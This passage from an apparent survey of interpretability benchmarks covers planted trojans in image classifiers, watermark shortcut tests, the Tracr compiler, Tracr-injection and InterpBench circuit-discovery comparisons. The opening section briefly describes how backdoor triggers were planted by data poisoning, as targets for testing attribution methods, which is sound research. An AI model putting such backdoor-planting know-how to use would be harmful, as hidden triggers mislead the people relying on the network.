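An even spread is too weak a baseline, because a watermark has sharp outlines and an edge detector would also put more than 5 percent of its weight there. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an edge detector as the baseline in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet50 classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule by which a trigger in the image switches the network's answer to an unrelated class. They planted the trojans by briefly retraining the network with a few altered images and labels, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each natural object.

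| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted patch | a smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | a jaguar-skin style makes any image a "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | a fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

These success rates are the evidence that the network relied on the triggers. The evidence is weaker for the natural objects, because the trigger failed more often than it worked.

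Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on only the patches, in ResNet50 and VGG19. They gave the methods an unrealistic advantage by supplying images that already contained the trigger. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and a mask of the patch, over 100 images. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it modestly on average. The patches had blurred edges, which should have made them harder for the edge detector to find.

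This score can also miss a patch that a map marks strongly. The maps could contain negative values, and if positive and negative values cancel out inside the patch, the correlation is near zero. Some of the poor scores may therefore reflect the measure rather than the maps. The target also favoured occlusion, which Casper and colleagues note has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

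They then tried nine tools that use the network to generate an image of the trigger, without needing an existing image that contains it. For each tool, 100 people looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options. No tool enabled people to choose correctly more than half the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and none worked for triggers that were styles. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which entrants set a new record on the benchmark, but reliable diagnosis remained difficult.

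### Easy targets and unexpected uses

Networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding an accidental flaw. Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. This is a reasonable argument for doubting methods that fail, but it gives no reason to trust a method that passes. Casper and colleagues, more cautiously, doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

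A saliency method that works on fixed patches may not work on faint triggers spread over the whole image. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) traced both kinds of trigger through the layers of transformers that classify images and found that the networks process them differently.

A harder problem is that a network may use the planted feature in a way its designers did not intend. Zhou and colleagues dealt with one such case by counting the region where a watermark is missing. Another case arises when a translucent watermark carries no information about the label but covers part of the animal. The network may then have to detect the watermark to subtract it, so a map that highlights the watermark would describe the computation correctly but still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

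### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many recent comparisons of saliency maps do not use planted features. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) and *DAVE* (2026) both score maps partly by how well they overlap the labelled object. If a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, a correct map would highlight the watermark instead of the horse and score low on this measure.

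*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. GradCAM-type methods located objects best in convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly in transformers with a form of attention that requires less computation.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) also used the scrambling test. In two fully scrambled networks, maps from LIME and a version of SHAP kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 to the originals, although their ranking of the pixels changed greatly. Both methods first divide the image into regions of similar colour, and those outlines stay the same whatever the network does.

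Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of planted features in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

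The researchers then gave all the networks the same test images, with and without the watermark, and applied five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's score back through the layers. In every condition, the watermark's pixels got about twice the average weight. Whether the image contained a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2 to 3 percent. An edge detector and the raw image behaved much like the attribution methods.

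The maps gave the watermark the most weight in networks trained without watermarks. Some of that weight may be correct, because the watermark lowered those networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. Comparing informative with uninformative watermarks is a cleaner test, and the maps barely differed between the two.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks, which performed as well as before. But three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermark less weight than the same area without it. Integrated gradients probably did this because its formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually zero. AttributionLab had found the same sensitivity to the baseline.

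The study tests older but still popular methods, with default settings, on one type of convolutional network. It also discards the signs of the maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to respond most clearly to scrambling. A signed map might distinguish a watermark that counts towards "dog" from one that has no effect on the output.

These results complicate a well-known success from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a classifier of horses and cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be much more common in one class. Clark and colleagues' evidence suggests that the maps might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both. The watermark's uneven distribution was what pointed to a shortcut, and researchers can test for one directly by covering the watermark and seeing whether the classifier's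 answer changes.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that explanation-based audits have repeatedly uncovered hidden flaws in accurate models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages saliency over segments of many images and reports detecting planted shortcuts even when only a few images contain them. To rule out Clark and colleagues' explanation, such a test needs a second network, trained on images where the same conspicuous feature is equally common but unrelated to the label.

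## Tracr, a compiler from programs to transformer weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because every weight follows from the program, researchers can check an interpretability method against a complete description of what the network does. With a planted watermark, they know only what a classifier relies on, not how it gets from the watermark to an answer.

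### Transformer parts and RASP operations

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it, which lets earlier layers pass information to later ones.

The layers alternate between two types. An MLP layer treats each position separately. It multiplies the numbers there by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of one or more attention heads. If X is the residual stream with one row per position, a head adds

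A X W<sub>OV</sub>, where A = softmax(X W<sub>QK</sub> X<sup>T</sup>).

The matrix W<sub>QK</sub> gives every pair of positions a score. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and higher scores get much larger weights. Each position therefore receives a weighted average of information from the sequence. W<sub>OV</sub> determines what information is averaged and where in the stream it goes.

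Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 to mirror these parts. A RASP variable has one value per position. For the input "hello", the variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations, such as multiplying `indices` by 3, change each value separately, as an MLP layer does. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` compares positions and produces a grid of ones and zeros, and `aggregate` averages the values that each row of the grid selects. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, a row that selects the first two gives 15.

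### Compiling a program in six steps

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The line `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. Next, `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. Finally, `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

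| Step | What the compiler does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draws the program as a graph of operations | `tokens` leads to `is_x`, which leads to `frac_prevs` |
| 2 | Works out which values each variable can take | `is_x` can be 0 or 1 |
| 3 | Translates each operation separately into an MLP block or an attention head | `is_x` becomes an MLP block, `frac_prevs` a head |
| 4 | Assigns the blocks to layers | The MLP block has to come before the head |
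| 5 | Gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and stacks the layers | 14 dimensions, four layers |
| 6 | Writes out the weights in the format of a standard transformer | W<sub>QK</sub> and W<sub>OV</sub> split into four smaller matrices |

Variables in the residual stream are either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number. Each variable keeps its dimensions in every layer, including layers that don't use it.

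Tracr rejects some valid RASP programs. RASP allows a selection such as "positions that meet condition A or condition B", and the obvious way to build one is to add the scores for the two conditions. A position that meets both conditions then scores 2 and a position that meets only one scores 1, so the softmax gives nearly all the weight to the position that meets both. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two conditions use separate variables, no choice of weights for a single head solves this problem except in special cases. After rewriting a few programs, they could still compile a program for every task in the original RASP paper.

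### The program on the input "xacx"

Tracr places a start marker before every input. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the token, the position and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The final contents of the stream are as follows, without the start marker and the tokens that do not occur.

| Dimensions | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
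| token is "x" | input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| token is "a" | input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| token is "c" | input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| position (one dimension each) | input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| constant | input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to begin with an attention layer. The first MLP layer then reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`.

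In the second attention layer, a selected position gets a score of 100 and any other position 0. The softmax weights have to add up to 1, so some position must receive weight even when a row selects nothing. The start marker gets a score of 50, so it receives all the weight in that case and practically none otherwise. At "c", the head selects three positions, each with a weight of one third, and the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3. At the final "x", the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 1/2. The last MLP layer does nothing either, and the model outputs the contents of `frac_prevs`. An interpretability method that assigns a role to the first or last layer is therefore wrong about that layer.

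### Forcing variables to share dimensions

Lindner and colleagues induced superposition in a compiled model by squeezing its variables into fewer dimensions. They chose a matrix W that compresses the D dimensions of the residual stream to a smaller number d. The model multiplies by W whenever a layer writes to the stream and by W<sup>T</sup> whenever a layer reads from it. If a layer writes h, the next one reads

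h W W<sup>T</sup>.

Each diagonal entry of WW<sup>T</sup> measures how well one variable is preserved, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much one variable leaks into another. When d is smaller than D, some loss or leakage is unavoidable.

They trained only W and left all the other weights as compiled, minimising the average over inputs of

L<sub>out</sub> + L<sub>layer</sub>, where L<sub>layer</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖h<sub>i</sub> − ĥ<sub>i</sub>‖².

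L<sub>out</sub> penalises differences between the outputs of the original and compressed models. L<sub>layer</sub> compares their outputs at every layer to keep the compressed model close to the program's intermediate steps.

The "x" program needed only about 6 of its 14 dimensions to work as well as before. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept dimensions of their own. Training discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses. The position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because each token has only one position, so at most one of these dimensions is active at a time. `is_x` also shared some space with the input dimension for "x", which carries the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that compresses without reference to the task,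 did not separate useful variables from useless ones like this.

A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's target position, and then moves the number there. For 7, 2, 5 the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would mean a match. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compiled model stores as a categorical variable and the compressed model seems to store as a single number.

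So the compressed model got the right answers in a somewhat different way from the program, despite a loss term meant to prevent this. Compression makes a compiled model more like a trained one, but Lindner and colleagues concede that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth.

### Circuit discovery with a compiled answer key

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a search method called ACDC on two uncompressed Tracr models. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the activation passing along one connection at a time, measures how much the output changes, and permanently removes the connection if the change is below a threshold. The researchers compared ACDC with two methods adapted from network pruning. Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a mask that switches components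 on or off, and HISP ranks components by a score based on gradients.

One compiled model runs the "x" program, and its circuit has 10 connections. The other reverses a list, and its circuit has 15. The researchers also used three circuits found by hand in trained language models: GPT-2's name circuit, its circuit for choosing a later year in a sentence about dates, and a small model's circuit for completing Python documentation.

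They scored each method by running it at many thresholds and plotting the share of correct connections it found against the share of wrong ones it included. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if the method can separate the two perfectly. They joined the points pessimistically, so a method with a single setting that included half of the correct connections and half of the wrong ones would score only 0.25.

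| Circuit | ACDC, other input | SP, other input | HISP, other input | ACDC, zeros | SP, zeros | HISP, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| Trained: names | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Trained: later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
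| Trained: documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly on both when it replaced them with activations from another input. The second method can detect only what differs between the two inputs. In the "x" program, `prevs` depends only on the positions, which are the same for every input of the same length, so the replacement doesn't change it. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position information in the second input, and the table shows the scores after this correction.

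On the trained models, by contrast, ACDC and SP did better with activations from another input on all three circuits. A researcher who chose the replacement value by testing on compiled models would have chosen zeros and got worse results on GPT-2. The scores for trained circuits are less certain because people drew up the answer keys, but for ACDC on the name circuit, the difference between 0.869 and 0.539 is large.

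A later method, Edge Pruning, also recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trained a mask over all the connections at once. They replaced the masked connections with zeros on the compiled models but with activations from another input on GPT-2, so the perfect score came from a different version of the method than the one they applied to language models. ACDC also got the maximum score on both compiled programs, so these tests were too easy to show which method is better. On GPT-2's name task, with 200 examples and equally small circuits, the output of Edge Pruning's circuit diverged from the full model's by 0.25 and that of ACDC's circuit by 0.92.

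In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how closely these circuits fit the textbook idea of a circuit. They tested whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains no information about the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is necessary. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the last two, the documentation circuit passed only the last, and the name and later-year circuits failed all three. This may be partly because people drew the trained circuits incorrectly. Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of the connections from two of them with little effect. Either way, success on a compiled circuit shows only that a method works on an unusually clean circuit.

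### How the choice of units changes the answer

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also reports that, even when the program is known exactly, how well a simple sum of separate contributions explains the output depends on the dimensions used to measure it. The researchers compiled programs that detect an A followed by a B in sequences of A, B and C. The compiled model has a dimension for the finished result, "AB detected", and in the compiler's own dimensions the output is a simple sum of separate contributions. When the researchers hid the finished detector and kept only the dimensions for "previous token is A" and "current token is B", such a sum explained only about half of the variation.

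A short calculation shows why. Let a and b be 1 when the respective condition holds and 0 otherwise. With three equally likely symbols, each condition holds a third of the time. The best additive approximation to the product ab is

(a + b)/3 − 1/9,

which gives 5/9 when both conditions hold and the answer should be 1. Its average squared error is 4/81, against a total variance of 8/81, so it explains exactly half. Adding the product ab as a term of its own made the fit perfect.

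One method can therefore report two interacting inputs, another can report a single detector, and both can be correct about the same compiled model. The compiler's labels match the single-detector description, so scoring methods only against those labels would mark the two-input description as wrong.

The same experiments show that setting dimensions to zero can give misleading results in a compiled model. In the version that stores the result as True or False, after the detector's dimensions were set to zero, the remaining output predicted worse than a constant guess. The model has one dimension for True and another for False, and one of them is always active in normal use, so the model's last step cannot produce a sensible output when both are zero.

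### TracrBench

Two programs are a small basis for judging a method, but RASP programs are slow to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them. They checked each program on 1,000 inputs, compiled it, and checked the compiled transformer on the same inputs. GPT-4-turbo, given 20 examples and five attempts per task, wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly, mostly the easier ones. It solved 96 percent of the same tasks in Python. The researchers wrote the missing programs by hand and published 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most of the programs are short, with around six RASP operations, but the longest has 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

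Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. The collection is small, and compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones in how many are zero and in the rank of their matrices (roughly, how many independent directions a matrix uses).

### Success and failure for the wrong reasons

These differences are the main objection to using compiled models as test cases. Most compiled weights are zero, so a connection the program doesn't use often has no effect at all, whereas in a trained network it would usually have a small one. Each variable has its own dimensions, so someone can read `is_x` directly from one number in the stream. In a trained network with superposition, the same number might mix many features.

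In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a neural network on pairs of compiled weights and RASP programs to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 percent of the programs it wrote computed the same thing as the original. The researchers attribute this to the simple form of compiled weights, so the result gives little reason to expect similar success on trained weights.

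Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. If so, failure on a compiled model would still count against a method, even though success proves little. But ACDC with activations from another input seems to be a counterexample, since it scored 0.869 on GPT-2's name circuit but 0.200 on the compiled list reversal. Lindner and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that some methods might depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack.

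Lindner and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their compiler. RASP programs produce a definite output, whereas a language model produces probabilities, and many components of real models make some token only a little more or less likely. RASP's attention either selects a position or does not. Tracr also uses hand-made blocks and omits layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream in most real transformers. The researchers expect better compilers to remove some of these limits, but they expect compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones. They advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method.

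They also mention a simple remedy for one of the problems, which is to rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match. This mixes the variables across dimensions without changing the output. A researcher could score a method before and after the rotation. If the score fell sharply, the method had probably been reading variables off single dimensions.

### Later compilers and uses

*ALTA* (2024) introduces another language and compiler, which can also produce transformers that repeat a layer as many times as the input requires. It has limited support for numerical computation and, like RASP, cannot represent probabilistic outputs. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) also covers AlgorithmicLM, a 2025 project on combining separately compiled algorithms. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) turns an explanation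 directly into weights that implement it, without a special language or compiler. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from trained transformers.

Lindner and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever compile a full language model with Tracr. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles one language model into the weights of another, but the inserted model was trained, so it has no readable program to check an interpretability method's results against.

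A compiled program is more useful for testing interpretability methods when it is put into a model that also has ordinary trained weights, an approach similar to InterpBench's. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) started with GPT-2-large, already trained on ordinary text. They compiled three programs, for checking balanced brackets, counting the letter x and adding two numbers. Then they trained GPT-2 on each task with an extra loss term that rewarded it for carrying the compiled model's variables in its residual stream. Another loss term kept its behaviour on ordinary text close to the original.

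The resulting models solved 99.9, 99.2 and 95.0 percent of test cases, slightly fewer than models trained on the same tasks without the compiled program. Adding noise to the part of the stream that carried the program's variables hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the models use that part.

Models with a planted program don't always follow it, however. On bracket strings three times as long as those in training, the model with the planted program was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.6 percent for a model trained the ordinary way. On counting tasks three times as long, it was right only 2.8 percent of the time, and on sums of four-digit numbers only 0.9 percent. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model no longer seems to represent the program's variables on inputs very different from the training data. The program can therefore serve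 as an answer key only for inputs like those the model was trained on.

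## InterpBench, trained transformers with a known circuit

The algorithm in a compiled transformer is fully known, but the weights look nothing like those of an ordinary trained network. In *InterpBench*, Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues keep the algorithm known but get the weights from training. They compile a program with Tracr, then train a new transformer to carry out the same steps in components they chose beforehand.

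InterpBench trains the new transformer to match the program's outputs on its inputs, and also to respond correctly when its activations are swapped. Without the second kind of training, the transformer could learn a different algorithm with the same results.

### The interchange loss and the strictness loss

Their starting point is interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It needs a map Π that assigns each component of the compiled model to one or more components of the new network. Let P(b, V ← s) be the compiled model's output on a base input b when its component V takes the value it has on a source input s. Let N(b, Π(V) ← s) be the new network's output after the corresponding swap. The training loss is

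L<sub>interchange</sub> = Σ<sub>b,s</sub> Loss( P(b, V ← s), N(b, Π(V) ← s) ),

where Loss is a standard measure of the difference between two outputs.

For example, Tracr's program for the fraction of "x" tokens so far has a variable `is_x`, which is 1, 0, 0, 1 on the input "xacx" and 0, 0, 1, 1 on "ccxx". If the compiled model runs on "xacx" but takes `is_x` from "ccxx", it outputs 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2. The new network should output the same four numbers when it runs on "xacx" and the component assigned to `is_x` takes its activations from "ccxx".

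This loss never tests the components that Π leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three units, of which only A is in the circuit. Suppose A computes 3x, B computes x + 1 and C computes 1 − x, and the output is their sum.

| Intervention on the input 1 | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A takes its value from the input 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
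| B takes its value from the input 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The three units always add up to 3x + 2, so the network is perfectly accurate. Swapping in A's value from x = 4 gives 14, the correct output for that input, so the interchange loss is zero. B and C always add up to 2, but swapping B alone changes the output from 5 to 8.

The strict version of the training adds a second loss for every component U outside the circuit:

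L<sub>strict</sub> = Σ<sub>b,s</sub> Loss( y<sub>b</sub>, N(b, U ← s) ),

where y<sub>b</sub> is the correct output for b. Swapping U should make no difference. With squared error as the measure, the last row of the table would cost (8 − 5)² = 9, so training would push B towards a value that does not depend on the input. A third loss compares the network's ordinary output, without any swap, with the correct one.

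Gupta and colleagues trained networks with and without the strictness loss, then swapped each component in turn. In networks trained without the loss, swapping some components outside the circuit often changed the output. In the 16 main compiled-program models, which were trained with the loss, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of outputs, and for nearly all of these components it changed none.

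For most of the other models, which were added later, training swapped a random half of the components outside the circuit at once. If training swaps only one at a time, the others can learn to compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

### The 86 models and how realistic they are

The collection contains 86 models, 85 of which are based on compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The programs perform tasks such as removing repeated tokens, flagging messages that contain spam keywords, or checking whether each number is prime. The remaining model follows a simplified three-step version of GPT-2's name circuit. One step finds the repeated name, the next passes this information on, and the third raises the scores of all the other names.

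The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually have one or two. The extra heads give a search method heads outside the circuit to reject. The researchers choose at random which heads in a layer belong to the circuit.

To check realism, InterpBench also trained "natural" transformers on the correct answers alone. For one layer of the networks for the "x" task, it measured the distance between each network's weight distribution and the natural network's, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. This is a weak check, because shuffling the weights would ruin a network without changing their distribution.

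Their second check compared behaviour by running the search method ACDC on each network at many thresholds, setting everything it rejected to its average activation, and recording the accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the natural networks' accuracy was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. It was 0.86 for networks trained without the strictness loss, so forcing components outside the circuit to do nothing may make the networks somewhat less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. They gave all the networks in this comparison the compiled model's layout, so the result does not cover the extra heads.

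Planted circuits still stand out from the rest of the network much more clearly than natural ones do. Swapping a component of the planted name circuit changes the answer in 48 to 100 percent of cases. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published name circuit changes the answer in 2.8 percent of cases on average, and some components outside that circuit have larger effects than some inside it.

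### Five ways to search for a circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the collection to compare five search methods. One is ACDC, which runs the network for every connection it tests. Two others are versions of subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over parts of the network and penalizes the number of parts left on. One version masks components (nodes), and the other masks connections (edges).

Edge attribution patching avoids separate ablations by estimating their effects from a gradient. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its score for the connection from component u to component v as

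score(u → v) = (x<sub>u</sub> − x′<sub>u</sub>) · ∂L/∂x<sub>v</sub>.

Here x<sub>u</sub> is the activation of u on the normal input, x′<sub>u</sub> is its activation on a corrupted input, and L measures performance on the task. The gradient measures how sensitive L is to a small change in the input to v. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all connections.

It gives both connections of the OR gate y = min(1, a + b) a score of zero, because the slope is zero when both units are at 1. The fifth method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the normal activations. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 until they reach 1/2 and 0 after that. The average slope is 1/2, so each connection scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to the whole change in the output.

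### Scoring a ranking of connections

InterpBench follows Conmy and colleagues in scoring each method by the area under the ROC curve. If a network has four connections, two of which belong to the planted circuit, and a method gives them the scores below, lowering the threshold adds the connections to the method's proposed circuit one at a time.

| Connection admitted | Score | In the circuit? | Circuit connections found so far | Other connections admitted so far |
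|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.9 | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| second | 0.6 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| third | 0.4 | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| fourth | 0.1 | no | 1 | 1 |

With the last column as the horizontal axis and the one before it as the height, the curve is at 1/2 over the first half and at 1 over the second, so the area is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

The area also equals the share of correctly ordered pairs, where each pair has one connection from the circuit and one from outside it. Here, three of the four pairs are correctly ordered. A random ranking scores 1/2 on average.

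A method can have a high area and still make many errors when the circuit is small. If 10 connections belong to the circuit and 1,000 do not, an area of 0.95 means that, on average, 50 wrong connections rank above a correct one. The area also doesn't determine where to set the threshold, which is difficult to choose in a model whose circuit is unknown.

### ACDC against the other methods

Gupta and colleagues ran all five methods on the 16 main compiled-program models and compared their areas. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is better than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

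| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly did better than node-level probing and plain attribution patching. The difference between ACDC and probing was less clear in the earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues.

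In the table, edge-level probing has a smaller p-value than integrated gradients even though its effect size is closer to 0.5. The researchers name an unpaired test, but with 16 models, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that test, not 0.0004. Their numbers fit a paired test, which compares two methods on each model separately and can detect a small but consistent advantage. A paired test is sensible here because every method ran on the same models. It also means that ACDC's advantage over edge-level probing is slight, if it is real, and with ten comparisons among the five methods, a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence.

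Sixteen models were too few to tell integrated gradients and ACDC apart, so the data don't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks. On one model, which checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC, and they don't explain why.

Part of node-level probing's poor result may come from the scoring. The method selects components, not connections, so the researchers counted a connection as found whenever the method selected the components at both ends. Suppose the circuit contains the connections A → C and B → C but not A → B. If the method correctly selects A, B and C, A → B is also counted as found, which is an error. The edge-level version does not have this problem, and it scored significantly better.

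### How the planting affects the scores

Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test on the validation data. When a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, the slope of the usual loss with respect to that answer's score is 0.001. The researchers suggest that small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC.

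Small gradients alone would not hurt attribution patching, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking of the connections or the area under the curve. The gradients would have to shrink unevenly, for instance so that a few unusual inputs dominate the average. Researchers could test the explanation by saving copies of a network during training and running the methods on each. If plain attribution patching did well on the early copies and badly on the final one, its low score would reflect how long the network had trained.

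Planting the circuits had a second effect, which appeared under zero ablation. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing tokens so far from the fraction of opening ones, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed 75 percent of the outputs. In the "x" model, zeroing one outside component changed 43 percent. In the other models, zeroing an outside component changed at most 11 percent. Replacing outside components with averages instead of zeros had almost no effect in any of the models.

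The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. Suppose the network for 3x + 2 now has A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0. B is always 2, so swapping its value between inputs or replacing it with its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the output to 3x. The answer key leaves B out, so a method based on zero ablation would be penalized for including B, even though the network needs that 2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

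A circuit that is correct by construction can fail the standard test of faithfulness, in which researchers judge a discovered circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. When the ablated activations were replaced with averages, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. In the "x" model, practically none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and only 84 percent were within 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had swapped only one outside component at a time in these models, so many small effects may have added up. The researchers also point out that ablating so many components can push the remaining activations far outside their normal range.

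The key can also err by including too much. In the model that copies its input, one component listed in the circuit had no measurable effect when the researchers swapped its output or replaced it with its average. A method could lose points for reasonably leaving that component out.

### One algorithm per model

Each model runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks. A model with one task has few features and little need to store them in superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders. They argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in these models will not give faithful results on the largest language models. The small gradients are also a reason to be cautious about this argument, because a method might fail here because of the training recipe. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that covers a range of tasks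 and models, describes the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

The 86 models are also less varied than their number suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) counted 84 of them as based on compiled programs. One was defective, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, which leaves 35. Testing a method on those 48 therefore amounts to far fewer than 48 independent tests.

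Tan and colleagues also tried to add 30 programs from TracrBench with the same strict training. One failed to compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable networks. Strict training seems to work much better for some programs than for others, so a collection made this way probably over-represents algorithms that are easy to train into a network.
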